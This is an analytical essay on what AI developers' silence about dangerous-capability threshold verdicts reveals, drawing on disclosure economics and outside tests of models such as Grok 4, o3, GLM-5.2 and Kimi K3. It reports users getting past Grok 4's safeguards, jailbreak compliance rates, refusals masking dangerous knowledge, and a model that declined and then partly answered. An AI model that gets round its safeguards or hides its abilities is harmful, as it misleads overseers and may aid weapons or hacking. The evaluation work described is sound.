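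If unravelling applied to risk thresholds, a developer whose model was below the threshold would say so to avoid suspicion. A developer whose model had reached the threshold but who had strong safeguards would disclose that too, so that nobody assumed its safeguards were weak. Only developers with a dangerous model and poor safeguards would stay silent, and everyone could infer this from their silence.

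### The developer may have nothing to disclose

Buyers in the apple story know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom concedes that his version of this assumption is extreme, because it lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. In one of them, the manager may have no information. A manager with nothing to disclose has to stay silent, so a manager with bad news can also stay silent and pass as uninformed.

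The apples show how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of all sellers have never counted their apples, that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that buyers can't tell who has counted. Blank boxes now include a large group of ordinary ones, which hold 50 apples on average. Let *t* be the number of apples that buyers expect in a blank box. Sellers who have counted will label their boxes only if they have more than *t*, so buyers' expectations are correct when

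*t* = (50 + *t*²/200) / (1 + *t*/100).

The numerator adds up the apples in the uncounted boxes and in the boxes whose owners are hiding a low count, and the denominator adds up the shares of these two kinds of box. The solution is about 41 apples. Unravelling stops there, and every seller who has counted fewer than 41 stays silent and gets the price of a box of 41. An empty box, which was worth nothing when every seller had counted, now sells for not much less than an average one.

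Dangerous-capability evaluations fit this model much better than they fit the original. They take time and skilled people, and in 2025 no outsider could see whether a company had run them. One difference is that a developer could admit that it hadn't tested its AI system, and people would believe it because the admission would be embarrassing, which is presumably also why companies that skip tests don't announce it.

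### Disclosure may be costly, or not worth the trouble

A seller may also know the answer but find it expensive to share. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reviews this research, including Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a manager who wants a high share price must pay to disclose and so publishes only news good enough to justify the cost. If labelling a box costs the price of 10 apples, sellers with fewer than 20 leave it blank, and buyers correctly expect a blank box to hold 10 apples on average. The higher the cost, the better the news has to be before anyone publishes it.

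Verrecchia considers the most compelling drawback of disclosure to be that it gives competitors information they can use. He also notes that this drawback may fade with time, which gives a company a reason to publish late. A detailed account of how a new model performs is presumably more useful to rivals in its first week than three months later, so a delay like Google's doesn't in itself suggest bad news.

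The precision of the tests also matters. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that withholding information hurts a company more when the information is more precise, so the company discloses more. Dangerous-capability evaluations are far from precise, because the results depend on how hard the testers tried and the verdict often rests on judgment. Developers therefore lose less by withholding the results than a diamond seller would by refusing to state a stone's weight.

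Grossman's argument applies to statements that a third party can easily check, such as the number of oranges in a box. It doesn't apply to a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can settle what "best" means. A threshold determination falls somewhere between the two. A benchmark score is fairly easy to check if the test is public, but a company's overall judgment that its model doesn't meaningfully help a novice make a weapon is much closer to the doctor's claim. So a developer with a safe model may reasonably expect that saying it is safe will convince few people.

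### The audience may not react

Sellers label their boxes because buyers punish blank ones. If buyers don't, the whole process never starts.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it to a receiver or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If everyone reasoned as Grossman's buyers do, senders would reveal every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

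The senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the numbers they hadn't seen. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average, so their silence was not a mistake.

Receivers fell short in this way when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone interpreting an AI developer's silence also lacks that feedback, and is worse off because the developer may never publish the answer. Journalists and safety researchers are probably more suspicious than the receivers were, but they are a small part of the audience. Most people choosing a chatbot have no reason to think about virology tests.

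Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, provide some evidence that the real market puts little pressure on companies to disclose. They scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to risk testing, and concluded that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but gain little from a high one. In an unravelling market, the companies with the best news would be quick to publish it.

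### What silence does to the odds

Silence can still be evidence even when unravelling fails. Its strength depends on how often developers would stay silent in each possible situation. The example below shows how the inference works for 1,000 hypothetical releases of new models. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Situation at launch | Share of all releases | Chance that the developer is silent | Silent releases | Share of silent releases |
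|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, below the threshold | 50% | 10% | 50 | 12% |
| Tested, at or above the threshold | 20% | 50% | 100 | 24% |
| Not properly tested | 30% | 90% | 270 | 64% |
| All releases | 100% | | 420 | 100% |

For an outsider who knows only that the developer said nothing, the probability that the model was never properly tested rises from 30 to 64 percent.

Silence also raises the probability that a model is at or above the threshold, but by less. Of the 700 tested models, 200, or 29 percent, are at or above it. If untested models reach it at the same rate, the probability for any release is also 29 percent before anyone knows whether the developer will stay silent. The 420 silent releases include 100 tested models at or above the threshold and 270 untested models, of which about 77 would be at or above it. That makes about 177 of 420, or 42 percent.

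All of this increase comes from the assumption that developers who have tested their models are five times as likely to stay silent after a bad result as after a good one. If they instead stay silent 20 percent of the time whatever they find, perhaps because their lawyers review every report at the same slow pace, there are 410 silent releases: 100 tested and below the threshold, 40 tested and at or above it, and 270 untested. The chance that a silent developer hasn't tested properly is still high, at 66 percent. But the chance that the model is at or above the threshold is 117 out of 410, or 29 percent, the same as before taking the silence into account.

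Silence can be strong evidence of poor testing without being evidence of danger. To infer danger from silence, an outsider needs a reason to think that developers disclose less when their results are bad. Dye's and Verrecchia's models provide such a reason, as does the behavior of senders in laboratory experiments, but outsiders can't use either to estimate how large the effect is among AI companies.

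Assuming the worst would be a mistake even if developers were as calculating as Grossman's sellers. If developers with good results always published, those with bad results never did, and those that hadn't tested their models stayed silent 90 percent of the time as before, the chance that a silent developer's model is at or above the threshold would reach 59 percent. It would not reach 100 percent because the group would still include untested models, most of which are below the threshold.

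Suppose a reliable person tells an outsider that a silent developer ran proper tests. In the table, this rules out the 270 untested releases and leaves 150, of which 100 are at or above the threshold, so the probability that the model is at or above it rises from 42 to 67 percent. Hendrycks's denial about Grok 4 was meant to defend xAI, and it does help against the charge of carelessness, but it also gave anyone who believed it more reason to wonder what the tests had found. This effect depends on xAI having tested well and on bad results making developers quieter, and Hendrycks did not establish either.

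The assumption that untested models reach the threshold as often as tested ones may also be wrong. Developers may skip full testing mainly when they think a model is too weak to matter, which is roughly what OpenAI argued about GPT-4.1. If untested models reach the threshold half as often as tested ones, the probability of danger starts at 24 percent and rises to 33 percent. Untested models could also reach it more often than tested ones, if the companies that test least are pushing hardest for new abilities.

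### Do the late documents bear this out?

Three developers broke their silence later, so it is possible to see what they had been silent about.

Deep Research is the clearest case. It is also the mildest, because only the evidence came more than a day late. OpenAI says it tested the model before launch, and the Medium ratings in the model's system card put it in the first row of the table, for models that were tested and found to be below the threshold.

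Gemini 2.5 Pro also turned out to be below all of Google's thresholds. It belongs in the first row if Google had finished its framework tests by launch day. If not, it was in the third row at launch and moved to the first during the following month.

Grok 4 is the hardest to place because xAI had no published numerical threshold in July. If xAI already had the biology scores it released in August, which a developer might want to keep quiet, Grok 4 is closest to the second row. If it did not have them yet, Grok 4 belongs in the third.

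Anyone who had assumed the worst about all three would have been wrong about Deep Research and Gemini, so a late report isn't necessarily a cover-up. But these cases don't show that silence is usually harmless, and for several reasons they can't supply the missing rates.

Even if these three were a random sample of silent releases, finding two below the threshold would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with anywhere from 9 to 99 percent of all silent releases being below it.

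Documents published late are not a random sample, because each company decided whether and when to publish. The unravelling argument applies to them too, since a company is more likely to end its silence when it has something reassuring to report or has had time to add safeguards. The best test of the theory would be the releases about which the developer never published anything, such as Grok 3, but nobody outside the company knows which row they belong in.

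The rates in the third column of the table also require a count of the developers who published determinations. To learn how often a company with a bad result withholds it, an outsider would need to know about all the bad results, including the unpublished ones. Outsiders can count the published determinations, like the one for o3, but can't count the models that were tested without one being published. Having many more late documents wouldn't solve this, since they describe what a company knew when it wrote them and often leave out what it knew on launch day.

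### Innocent reasons for keeping quiet

Companies can stay silent for reasons unrelated to hiding danger. A reason that applies equally after good and bad results makes silence less informative about danger. If the reason applies mainly after bad results, silence is still a bad sign, even though the reason may be a decent one.

A team rushing to launch before a rival will postpone the paperwork whether its model is safe or dangerous. Google was in a hurry to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a month's delay in writing up results is unsurprising. However, no developer in these cases gave haste as its reason. Haste isn't entirely reassuring either, because a company in a hurry may cut short the tests as well as the report.

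A shortage of staff may also explain some of the silence. xAI's four technical safety staff could hardly have produced the kind of documents that OpenAI and Google publish. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index, which suggests that disclosure depends a good deal on effort. But even a small team can write one sentence saying whether a model has reached a threshold, if someone has determined the answer.

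Some companies are secretive in general. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index, tied for last with the image-generation company Midjourney, and most of the indicators are unrelated to dangerous capabilities. When a company discloses little about its training data, computing power or users, its silence about risk thresholds is partly habit, so outsiders can infer less about the model from it. The same silence would be more alarming from a company that normally publishes a full card. Late or missing risk reports are also common across the industry. Only 4 of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at the time of release. That figure covers a wider range of risks than the thresholds in safety frameworks, so it is only a rough guide to how common silence about thresholds is.

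Silence is stronger evidence of a bad result when it comes from legal caution. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks may expose a company to more liability. A published finding that a model could help with a biological weapon would be very useful to someone suing the company after an attack, because it would prove that the company knew. A finding that the model was safe carries a smaller risk, mainly that it turns out to be wrong. Lawyers therefore have more reason to hold back bad results than good ones, and a company that follows their advice will be quieter when its model is dangerous, even if nobody there intends to deceive.

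The same is true of information hazards, meaning facts that could help someone do harm. Detailed results could show an attacker which steps towards a weapon a model can help with, and a company has more to withhold when the model can help with many. Sharing results also takes work and creates security risks, even with a small audience. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes this point about sharing internal test results with outside evaluators, and notes that companies worried about security may prefer to share only high-level information.

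A threshold determination is high-level information of this kind. Even publishing only the determination carries some risk, because announcing that a model has reached a biology threshold shows would-be attackers which model to try. OpenAI and Anthropic judged that risk acceptable when they published such determinations along with the safeguards they had added.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the same trade-off for outside evaluators who work inside a developer. Publishing nothing minimizes the risks of disclosure and may make developers more willing to let evaluators in. But the public can't judge the scope, quality or conclusions of the work, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. One alternative is to give the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details, while the evaluators keep control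 of the text. A developer reporting on its own model could similarly publish the verdict on launch day and mark where it left out details.

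## What can outside tests establish when the developer says nothing?

People who can use a model can test it, even if its developer has published nothing. They can measure its abilities directly, compare it with models whose developers did publish a risk-threshold determination, or check how easily they can bypass its safeguards. Governments, nonprofits, research laboratories and ordinary users all ran some of these tests in 2025 and 2026.

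### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

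In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on November 6. CAISI reported on December 12 that Kimi solved 40 percent of the challenges on Cybench, the hacking test that xAI also used for Grok 4. DeepSeek V3.1 also solved 40 percent, Claude Opus 4 solved 46.9 percent, and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5 percent and V3.1 scored 36.7 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 both scored about two-thirds.

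Neither evaluation shows whether a model crossed a risk threshold, because CAISI was measuring who was ahead. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates. A model can trail GPT-5 by a wide margin and still be good enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested Kimi on hacking, software, science and mathematics, but not on biological weapons. Because the instruction to publish concerns Chinese models, it did little to inform anyone about Grok 4 or GPT-4.1.

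Outside tests can also correct the impression left by a developer's own figures. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matched American models about two months older. In May 2026, CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen in advance, including some that no developer could have trained on.

CAISI's later tests came closer to measuring the abilities that thresholds describe. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai reported none of its own results for hacking or safeguards. CAISI found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Anthropic's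 Mythos Preview 57.2 percent.

Two weeks later, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

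That finding is close to the wording of Google's Cyber Autonomy 1 threshold, but Google also requires a drastic cut in the cost of such attacks, which the institutes did not measure. Their network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that the designers had built in. A developer would have to make the case that a model with this result was still below the threshold, but it could fairly cite those differences.

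### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, set its own risk thresholds and applied them to other developers' models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports tests of 18 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a "red line" should not go ahead. The lab found that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. It could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

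For example, a model crosses the yellow line for laboratory troubleshooting if its average error on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA, the two tests of faulty lab protocols from xAI's draft, is lower than that of human experts. The experts get 61.6 percent of the answers wrong on BioLP-bench and 21 percent on ProtocolQA, an average of 41.3 percent. Based on the lab's published scores, OpenAI's o4-mini came nearest to the line, with an average error of about 45 percent. DeepSeek's updated R1 was at about 51 percent, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B at 59 percent and Mistral Small 3.1 at 69 percent.

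For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which had no published thresholds, this is the closest thing to a determination that anyone produced in mid-2025, but it is rough. The lab calls its lines preliminary, and the Mistral model it tested was fairly small. It also says that it put little effort into elicitation, and that the leading models might already cross the line with more.

The lab's other biology line averages what a model knows with how often it refuses, so strong refusals can hide dangerous knowledge. One of the component tests, WMDP-Bio, also no longer distinguishes between models, since all 18 beat the human experts, including a Qwen model small enough to run on a home computer. The lab adds that earlier studies found that models with good scores on such questions gave people no significant benefit over using the internet.

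Grok 4 was not among the 18, but xAI later published its own scores for the same two troubleshooting tests. Grok 4 scored 47 percent on BioLP-bench and 76 percent on ProtocolQA, for an average error of 38.5 percent, which is past the yellow line. The comparison is imperfect because xAI removed its safeguards before testing and may have worked harder to get good answers. Still, by the only published outside standard of this kind, Grok 4 needed the stronger protections that go with a yellow rating.

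The laboratory tested Grok 4 itself for the February 2026 edition, though not on biology. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to five attempts at each of 32 hacking exercises. Grok 4 broke into one of the 17 simplest targets and none of the others. Its overall score of 0.012 out of 1 was the lowest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest at 0.335.

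This score is only weak evidence for xAI's claim that Grok 4 was far less capable at hacking than a human professional. A much smaller ByteDance model broke into about five of the 17 simple targets, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 percent that xAI reported for Grok 4 on Cybench. Refusals, or problems with the software connecting the model to its tools, could produce a score like this. The report is also inconsistent. Its text describes the ByteDance model as the worst performer and states that no model got past an up-to-date firewall, although the table lists three that did.

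### METR's measurement of Grok 4

METR measures how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists Grok 4 among the models it evaluated that summer. The estimate for Grok 4 was about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4's estimate was the highest until GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in August.

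METR's time-horizon estimates are precise enough to place Grok 4 among the leading models of mid-2025 but too uncertain to rank those models. For Claude Opus 4.1, METR (2025) estimated a time horizon of 1 hour 45 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 50 to 195 minutes.

A model that fails half of its two-hour tasks is far from fully automating AI research, which is what Google's threshold for autonomous AI research requires. This is somewhat reassuring about that risk, but it provides no evidence on the biology question.

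### The comparison with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stricter protections against theft and misuse intended for models that could substantially help people make weapons such as biological ones. Grok 4 came out in July, and later that month OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, as High capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI had not established that their systems were over the relevant thresholds, but took these steps as a precaution because they could not rule it out.

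Outsiders can draw an inference about Grok 4 without xAI's cooperation. Anthropic applied protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold. If Grok 4 was at least as capable in the relevant ways, Anthropic could not have ruled this out for Grok 4 either, and would have applied the same protections. Anthropic's rule is precautionary, requiring protections unless the company can rule out a crossing. This makes the inference easier, because a company that has tested a model less can rule out less.

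The general evidence is consistent with this. Besides METR's estimate, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports tests by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in which Grok 4 outscored Opus 4 on graduate-level science, coding and competition mathematics and tied with it on a broad test of knowledge.

But general ability is a poor guide to ability in biology, as Shanghai AI Lab's scores show. DeepSeek's updated R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7, 72.2 and 75.8 percent on a graduate-level science test, but 20.9, 44.6 and 30.3 percent on BioLP-bench. Inferring R1's laboratory skills from its science score would have put them at roughly twice their real level.

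Comparing biology scores directly is better. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) among the three public benchmarks that developers most commonly use to evaluate biorisk. TakeOverBench's web page *Biological weapons development* has VCT scores for many 2025 models, but none for Grok. The table shows these scores beside Shanghai AI Lab's scores and what each developer decided.

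| Model | VCT | BioLP-bench | WMDP-Bio | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI's own tests) | 60%, text questions only | 47% | 87% | Low risk with safeguards; no threshold determination |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | | | ASL-3 protections, like Opus 4 |
| o3 | 44% | | | Below High |
| o4-mini | 37% | 45.1% | 87.7% | Below High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | | | Below Google's threshold |
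| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 44.6% | 83.0% | Below Anthropic's threshold |

On BioLP-bench and WMDP-Bio, Grok 4 scores about the same as o4-mini and slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4, two models whose developers judged them to be below their risk thresholds. Grok 4 is clearly ahead only on VCT, where the scores are least comparable.

xAI's 60 percent covers only the text questions, while the other scores come from the full test. If xAI's later figure of 55 percent was for the full test, it is surprisingly high. SecureBio, the organisation that created VCT with the Center for AI Safety, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. SecureBio measured 52 percent, a higher score than any other leading model it had tested. It is unlikely that Grok 4 was better at virology than a model that came out nine months later, so xAI probably prompted the model or marked its answers differently.

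Even if xAI's method accounted for ten points of that 55 percent, Grok 4 would still be about level with o3 and Opus 4.1. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties.

The o3 row complicates this inference, because two careful companies reached different decisions about models with practically the same VCT score. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High in April, while Anthropic put Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 in August. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and in how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from these scores that Grok 4 would probably have met Anthropic's trigger, but not that it was over the threshold, since xAI had no comparable threshold.

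ChatGPT agent is a weaker reference point because OpenAI's decision covered a system that could browse and use a computer, while the tests in the table examine a model's answers to questions.

The same method can also show that a model is probably below a risk threshold. o4-mini, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold for cyber risks, scored 38.3 percent on the hacking exercises in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 13.3 percent and Mistral Small 3.1 scored 6.7 percent under the same conditions, so both were very likely below that threshold too. GPT-4.1 has no VCT score on TakeOverBench's list, but the closely related GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored 19 and 28 percent, far below o3. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 raised no new concerns looks sound on this evidence.

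In 2026, SecureBio made such comparisons easier by opening a public dashboard with results for models from nine companies. It says it runs its evaluations in identical configurations.

### What users found out about Grok 4's safeguards

In July and August 2025, users reported that Grok 4 had weak safeguards and would discuss dangerous subjects that other companies' models refused to discuss. One of them, Boaz Barak, complained about its advice on chemical weapons.

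Reports that Grok 4's safeguards failed matter because xAI's low-risk verdict depended on those safeguards. A faulty filter does less harm if the model has no dangerous knowledge, but xAI had conceded Grok 4's expertise in biology, so each credible report of a failure counted against its conclusion. If ordinary users could get past the safeguards out of curiosity, someone with a serious purpose could too.

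With little effort, users can refute a claim that a model's safeguards hold, because one clear failure is enough. No number of refusals can prove the claim. User reports are weak evidence of how often safeguards fail, though, because people post their successful attempts to bypass them and seldom mention the unsuccessful ones.

A long, confident answer may be wrong, and most users aren't qualified to tell. Even CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measures only whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are accurate. Some of Grok's answers may not have been failures under xAI's rules, since the company's revised draft allowed Grok to give dangerous information that was already easy to find.

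Test results can also go out of date within weeks, because a developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. xAI could have fixed the faults that users reported in July before it described its safeguards in August. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested the safeguards of a later model, Grok 4.6. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that the version then in service did better than any other model the company had tested, and much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. xAI adds that this version was the only one to score above 50 percent both on refusing disguised hazards and on completing routine work.

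Systematic tests avoid some of these problems by putting the same questions to every model. CAISI found that DeepSeek's updated R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates for dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent across models, with every open-weight model below 50 percent.

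Test results still depend heavily on which requests the tester chooses. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. A tester who tried only openly malicious requests would have concluded that its safeguards were strong. Refusals can also be misleading. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the answer anyway.

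### Time, access and effort

Outside testers normally begin testing a silent developer's model after its public release. CAISI's results for the original DeepSeek R1 appeared 253 days after the release. Grok 4 had been on sale for 221 days when Liu and colleagues finished their report. METR was quicker, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay measurements or lead METR to skip a release.

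Governments have become much faster at publishing test results. The joint results for Kimi K3 came out a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, early enough that they could have informed the decision to release them. Testing this quickly was less thorough, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

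Testers also rarely get a version without safeguards. If a model refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it knew the answer. Claude Opus 4, which the comparison with Grok 4 depends on, refused over 90 percent of SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave SecureBio a week's access before release with the biology filters switched off. When CAISI tested the abilities of the leading American models, their outer layer of safeguards was also disabled. Developers have to arrange such access, and one that won't publish a risk determination has little reason to do so.

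Open weights remove some of the limits on outside testing, so outsiders can study Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1 more thoroughly than Grok 3 or GPT-4.1. However, CAISI chose not to remove the refusals that Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.2.

Weak elicitation is the hardest of these problems to detect from the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and it says its own scores on one software test tend to be lower than other testers' because of its prompts, tools and computing budget. These gaps came from ordinary choices by a well-funded team. A developer knows its model's quirks, can run it for longer and can train a version to do its best on dangerous tasks. An outsider's high score shows that the model has at least that much ability at the test, but after a low score, such as the one Liu and colleagues got with Grok 4,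 the developer may be the only one who can tell whether the model or the test fell short.

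## How does silence compare with a disputed claim to be below a threshold?

xAI published no threshold determination for Grok 4. By contrast, OpenAI determined in April 2025 that o3 was below its High threshold for biology. It also published its evidence, which a careful reader can use to argue that the determination was wrong.

### OpenAI's case that o3 was below High

The threshold concerns meaningful help to novices, whom OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI reported four biology tests and included human scores for comparison on three of them.

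| Test | Task | o3's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about five stages of making a biological threat, from the idea to the release | Above 20% at every stage, for a version that rarely refuses | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 multiple-choice questions about lab problems | Above the human average | 40%, average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Explain how to fix 108 faulty lab protocols | Below 54% in every version; above 42% only for a version that browsed the web and rarely refused | 42%, median of 19 scientists with PhDs; 54%, their consensus |
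| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually get from hands-on work | Between 63% and 80% | 63%, 80th percentile of PhD experts; 80%, their consensus |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know a lot.

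OpenAI was fairly open about the remaining doubt. It repeated its February warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices, and it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. It described its scores as lower bounds, wrote that the long-form test was becoming too easy to show differences between models, and warned that its margins of error might be too narrow on small tests. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a score near 42 percent could differ by about nine points either way on a similar set of questions, and a model that scored slightly below the median scientist may really be slightly above.

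METR, which tested o3's ability to work on its own, cautioned that outsiders who test a finished model can give only limited assurances about its safety. OpenAI also gave the American and British government institutes early access to test o3's biological abilities, but its account of outside testing contains no results from either institute.

### Experts are the wrong comparison for novices

These figures support the serious objection that OpenAI mostly compared o3 with experts, although its threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice. A model can know less than a group of experts and still help a novice a great deal. On the tacit knowledge test, whose questions are meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience, o3 beat a score that only about one in five PhD experts exceeds. The test seems to measure the kind of knowledge a novice lacks.

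OpenAI didn't publish its indicative thresholds for these tests. If o3 stayed under all of them, the threshold for the tacit knowledge test must have been above 63 percent, and a reader would want to know why a model that outperforms most experts didn't cross it.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that two of the tests are multiple-choice, and that recognising a correct answer is much easier than making something work in a laboratory. Even the older GPT-4o beat the human average on the virology test, so passing it proves little. OpenAI described the open-ended ProtocolQA test as more realistic than the original, and most versions of o3 scored below the median scientist on it. But OpenAI never wrote that it had given this test more weight, so readers have to infer this defence.

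OpenAI made a more convincing case on hacking in the same card. One way for a model to reach High there is to carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets without human help. OpenAI built a simulated network like a small online shop's and gave o3 30 attempts to steal its data. The model failed every time, even with hints, and succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the attack code. This is direct evidence that o3 couldn't meet that part of the threshold. The nearest equivalent in biology would be a study comparing novices with and without the model's help, which OpenAI didn't report for o3.

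OpenAI's biology verdict on o3 may still have been right. More than nine months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a precaution, Holden Karnofsky, who works on the company's safety framework, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial whose results were not yet out. He calls this a "grey zone", where a developer can't make a good case either way. o3 was probably in it too, and OpenAI published a definite verdict on evidence that would also have supported saying it couldn't be sure.

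### The same parts for Grok 4

xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 provided none of this material.

| Part of the case | o3 in biology, April 16 | Grok 4, July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Meaningful help to novices | Placeholders in a draft that may not have covered the model |
| Tests | Four, each described | None disclosed |
| Results | Scores, with human comparisons for three tests | None |
| Who decided | Safety Advisory Group | Not disclosed |
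| Verdict | Below High | None |
| Remaining doubt | "On the cusp"; scores are lower bounds | None disclosed |

xAI had not disclosed any comparison of Grok 4 with people, so critics could not argue that it had chosen the wrong people for the comparison or misjudged the model. They could object only that the information was missing, and xAI therefore could not learn from criticism of its assessment.

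OpenAI's disclosure was more useful than xAI's silence, though its case that o3 was below the threshold was incomplete. In April, OpenAI disclosed that o3's biology skills were close to a level it considered dangerous and that it expected to reach that level soon. Governments and biosecurity experts can use that information even if they think OpenAI set the threshold in the wrong place. Readers of xAI's July announcement learned that Grok 4 did well on exams, but not whether it was close to a dangerous level of capability.

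### What others can do with a published claim

Outsiders can partly check a published claim. They can assess whether OpenAI's evidence supports its conclusion, and the objection about novices is an example, but repeating the tests is harder. The virology questions were not public, and neither were the tacit knowledge questions, which OpenAI created with the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific. Keeping the questions private keeps the answers out of training data, but most outsiders must then trust the scores.

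Later events can also contradict a claim. OpenAI warned that its models would soon cross the threshold, and this prediction held up in July, when the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. If OpenAI had kept releasing much stronger models and judging them below the threshold, critics could have cited its warning against it.

Critics have used published rules against several developers. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as High for hacking. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI admitted in the model's safety report that its protections against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant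 to require those protections only for models that can also act alone for long periods. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's framework partly supports the company, because its description of the danger mentions hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition, and another passage requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in any tracked category. The critics' reading therefore fits the text better. They could make their case only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the classification.

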